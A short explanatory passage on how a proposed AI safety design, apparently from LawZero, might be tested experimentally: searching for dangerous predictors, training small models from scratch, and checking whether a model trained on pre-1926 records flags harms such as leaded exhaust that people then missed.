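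No published experiment yet shows that the full design works. The 2026 paper specifies what the software that separates claims from facts must do, but does not supply an algorithm. It suggests searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar training loss. This search could refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim. LawZero plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It also plans to retrain existing models in the new style, which would give quicker results but lose the mathematical guarantees.

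These experiments would mainly test honesty and capability. Researchers could test for missed harms by training a model only on records from before people recognised a particular harm, then asking it about that harm. If a model trained on records up to 1926 gave leaded exhaust a much higher probability of harm than the public did, without giving harmless products similarly high probabilities, it would have inferred something that its judges had missed.
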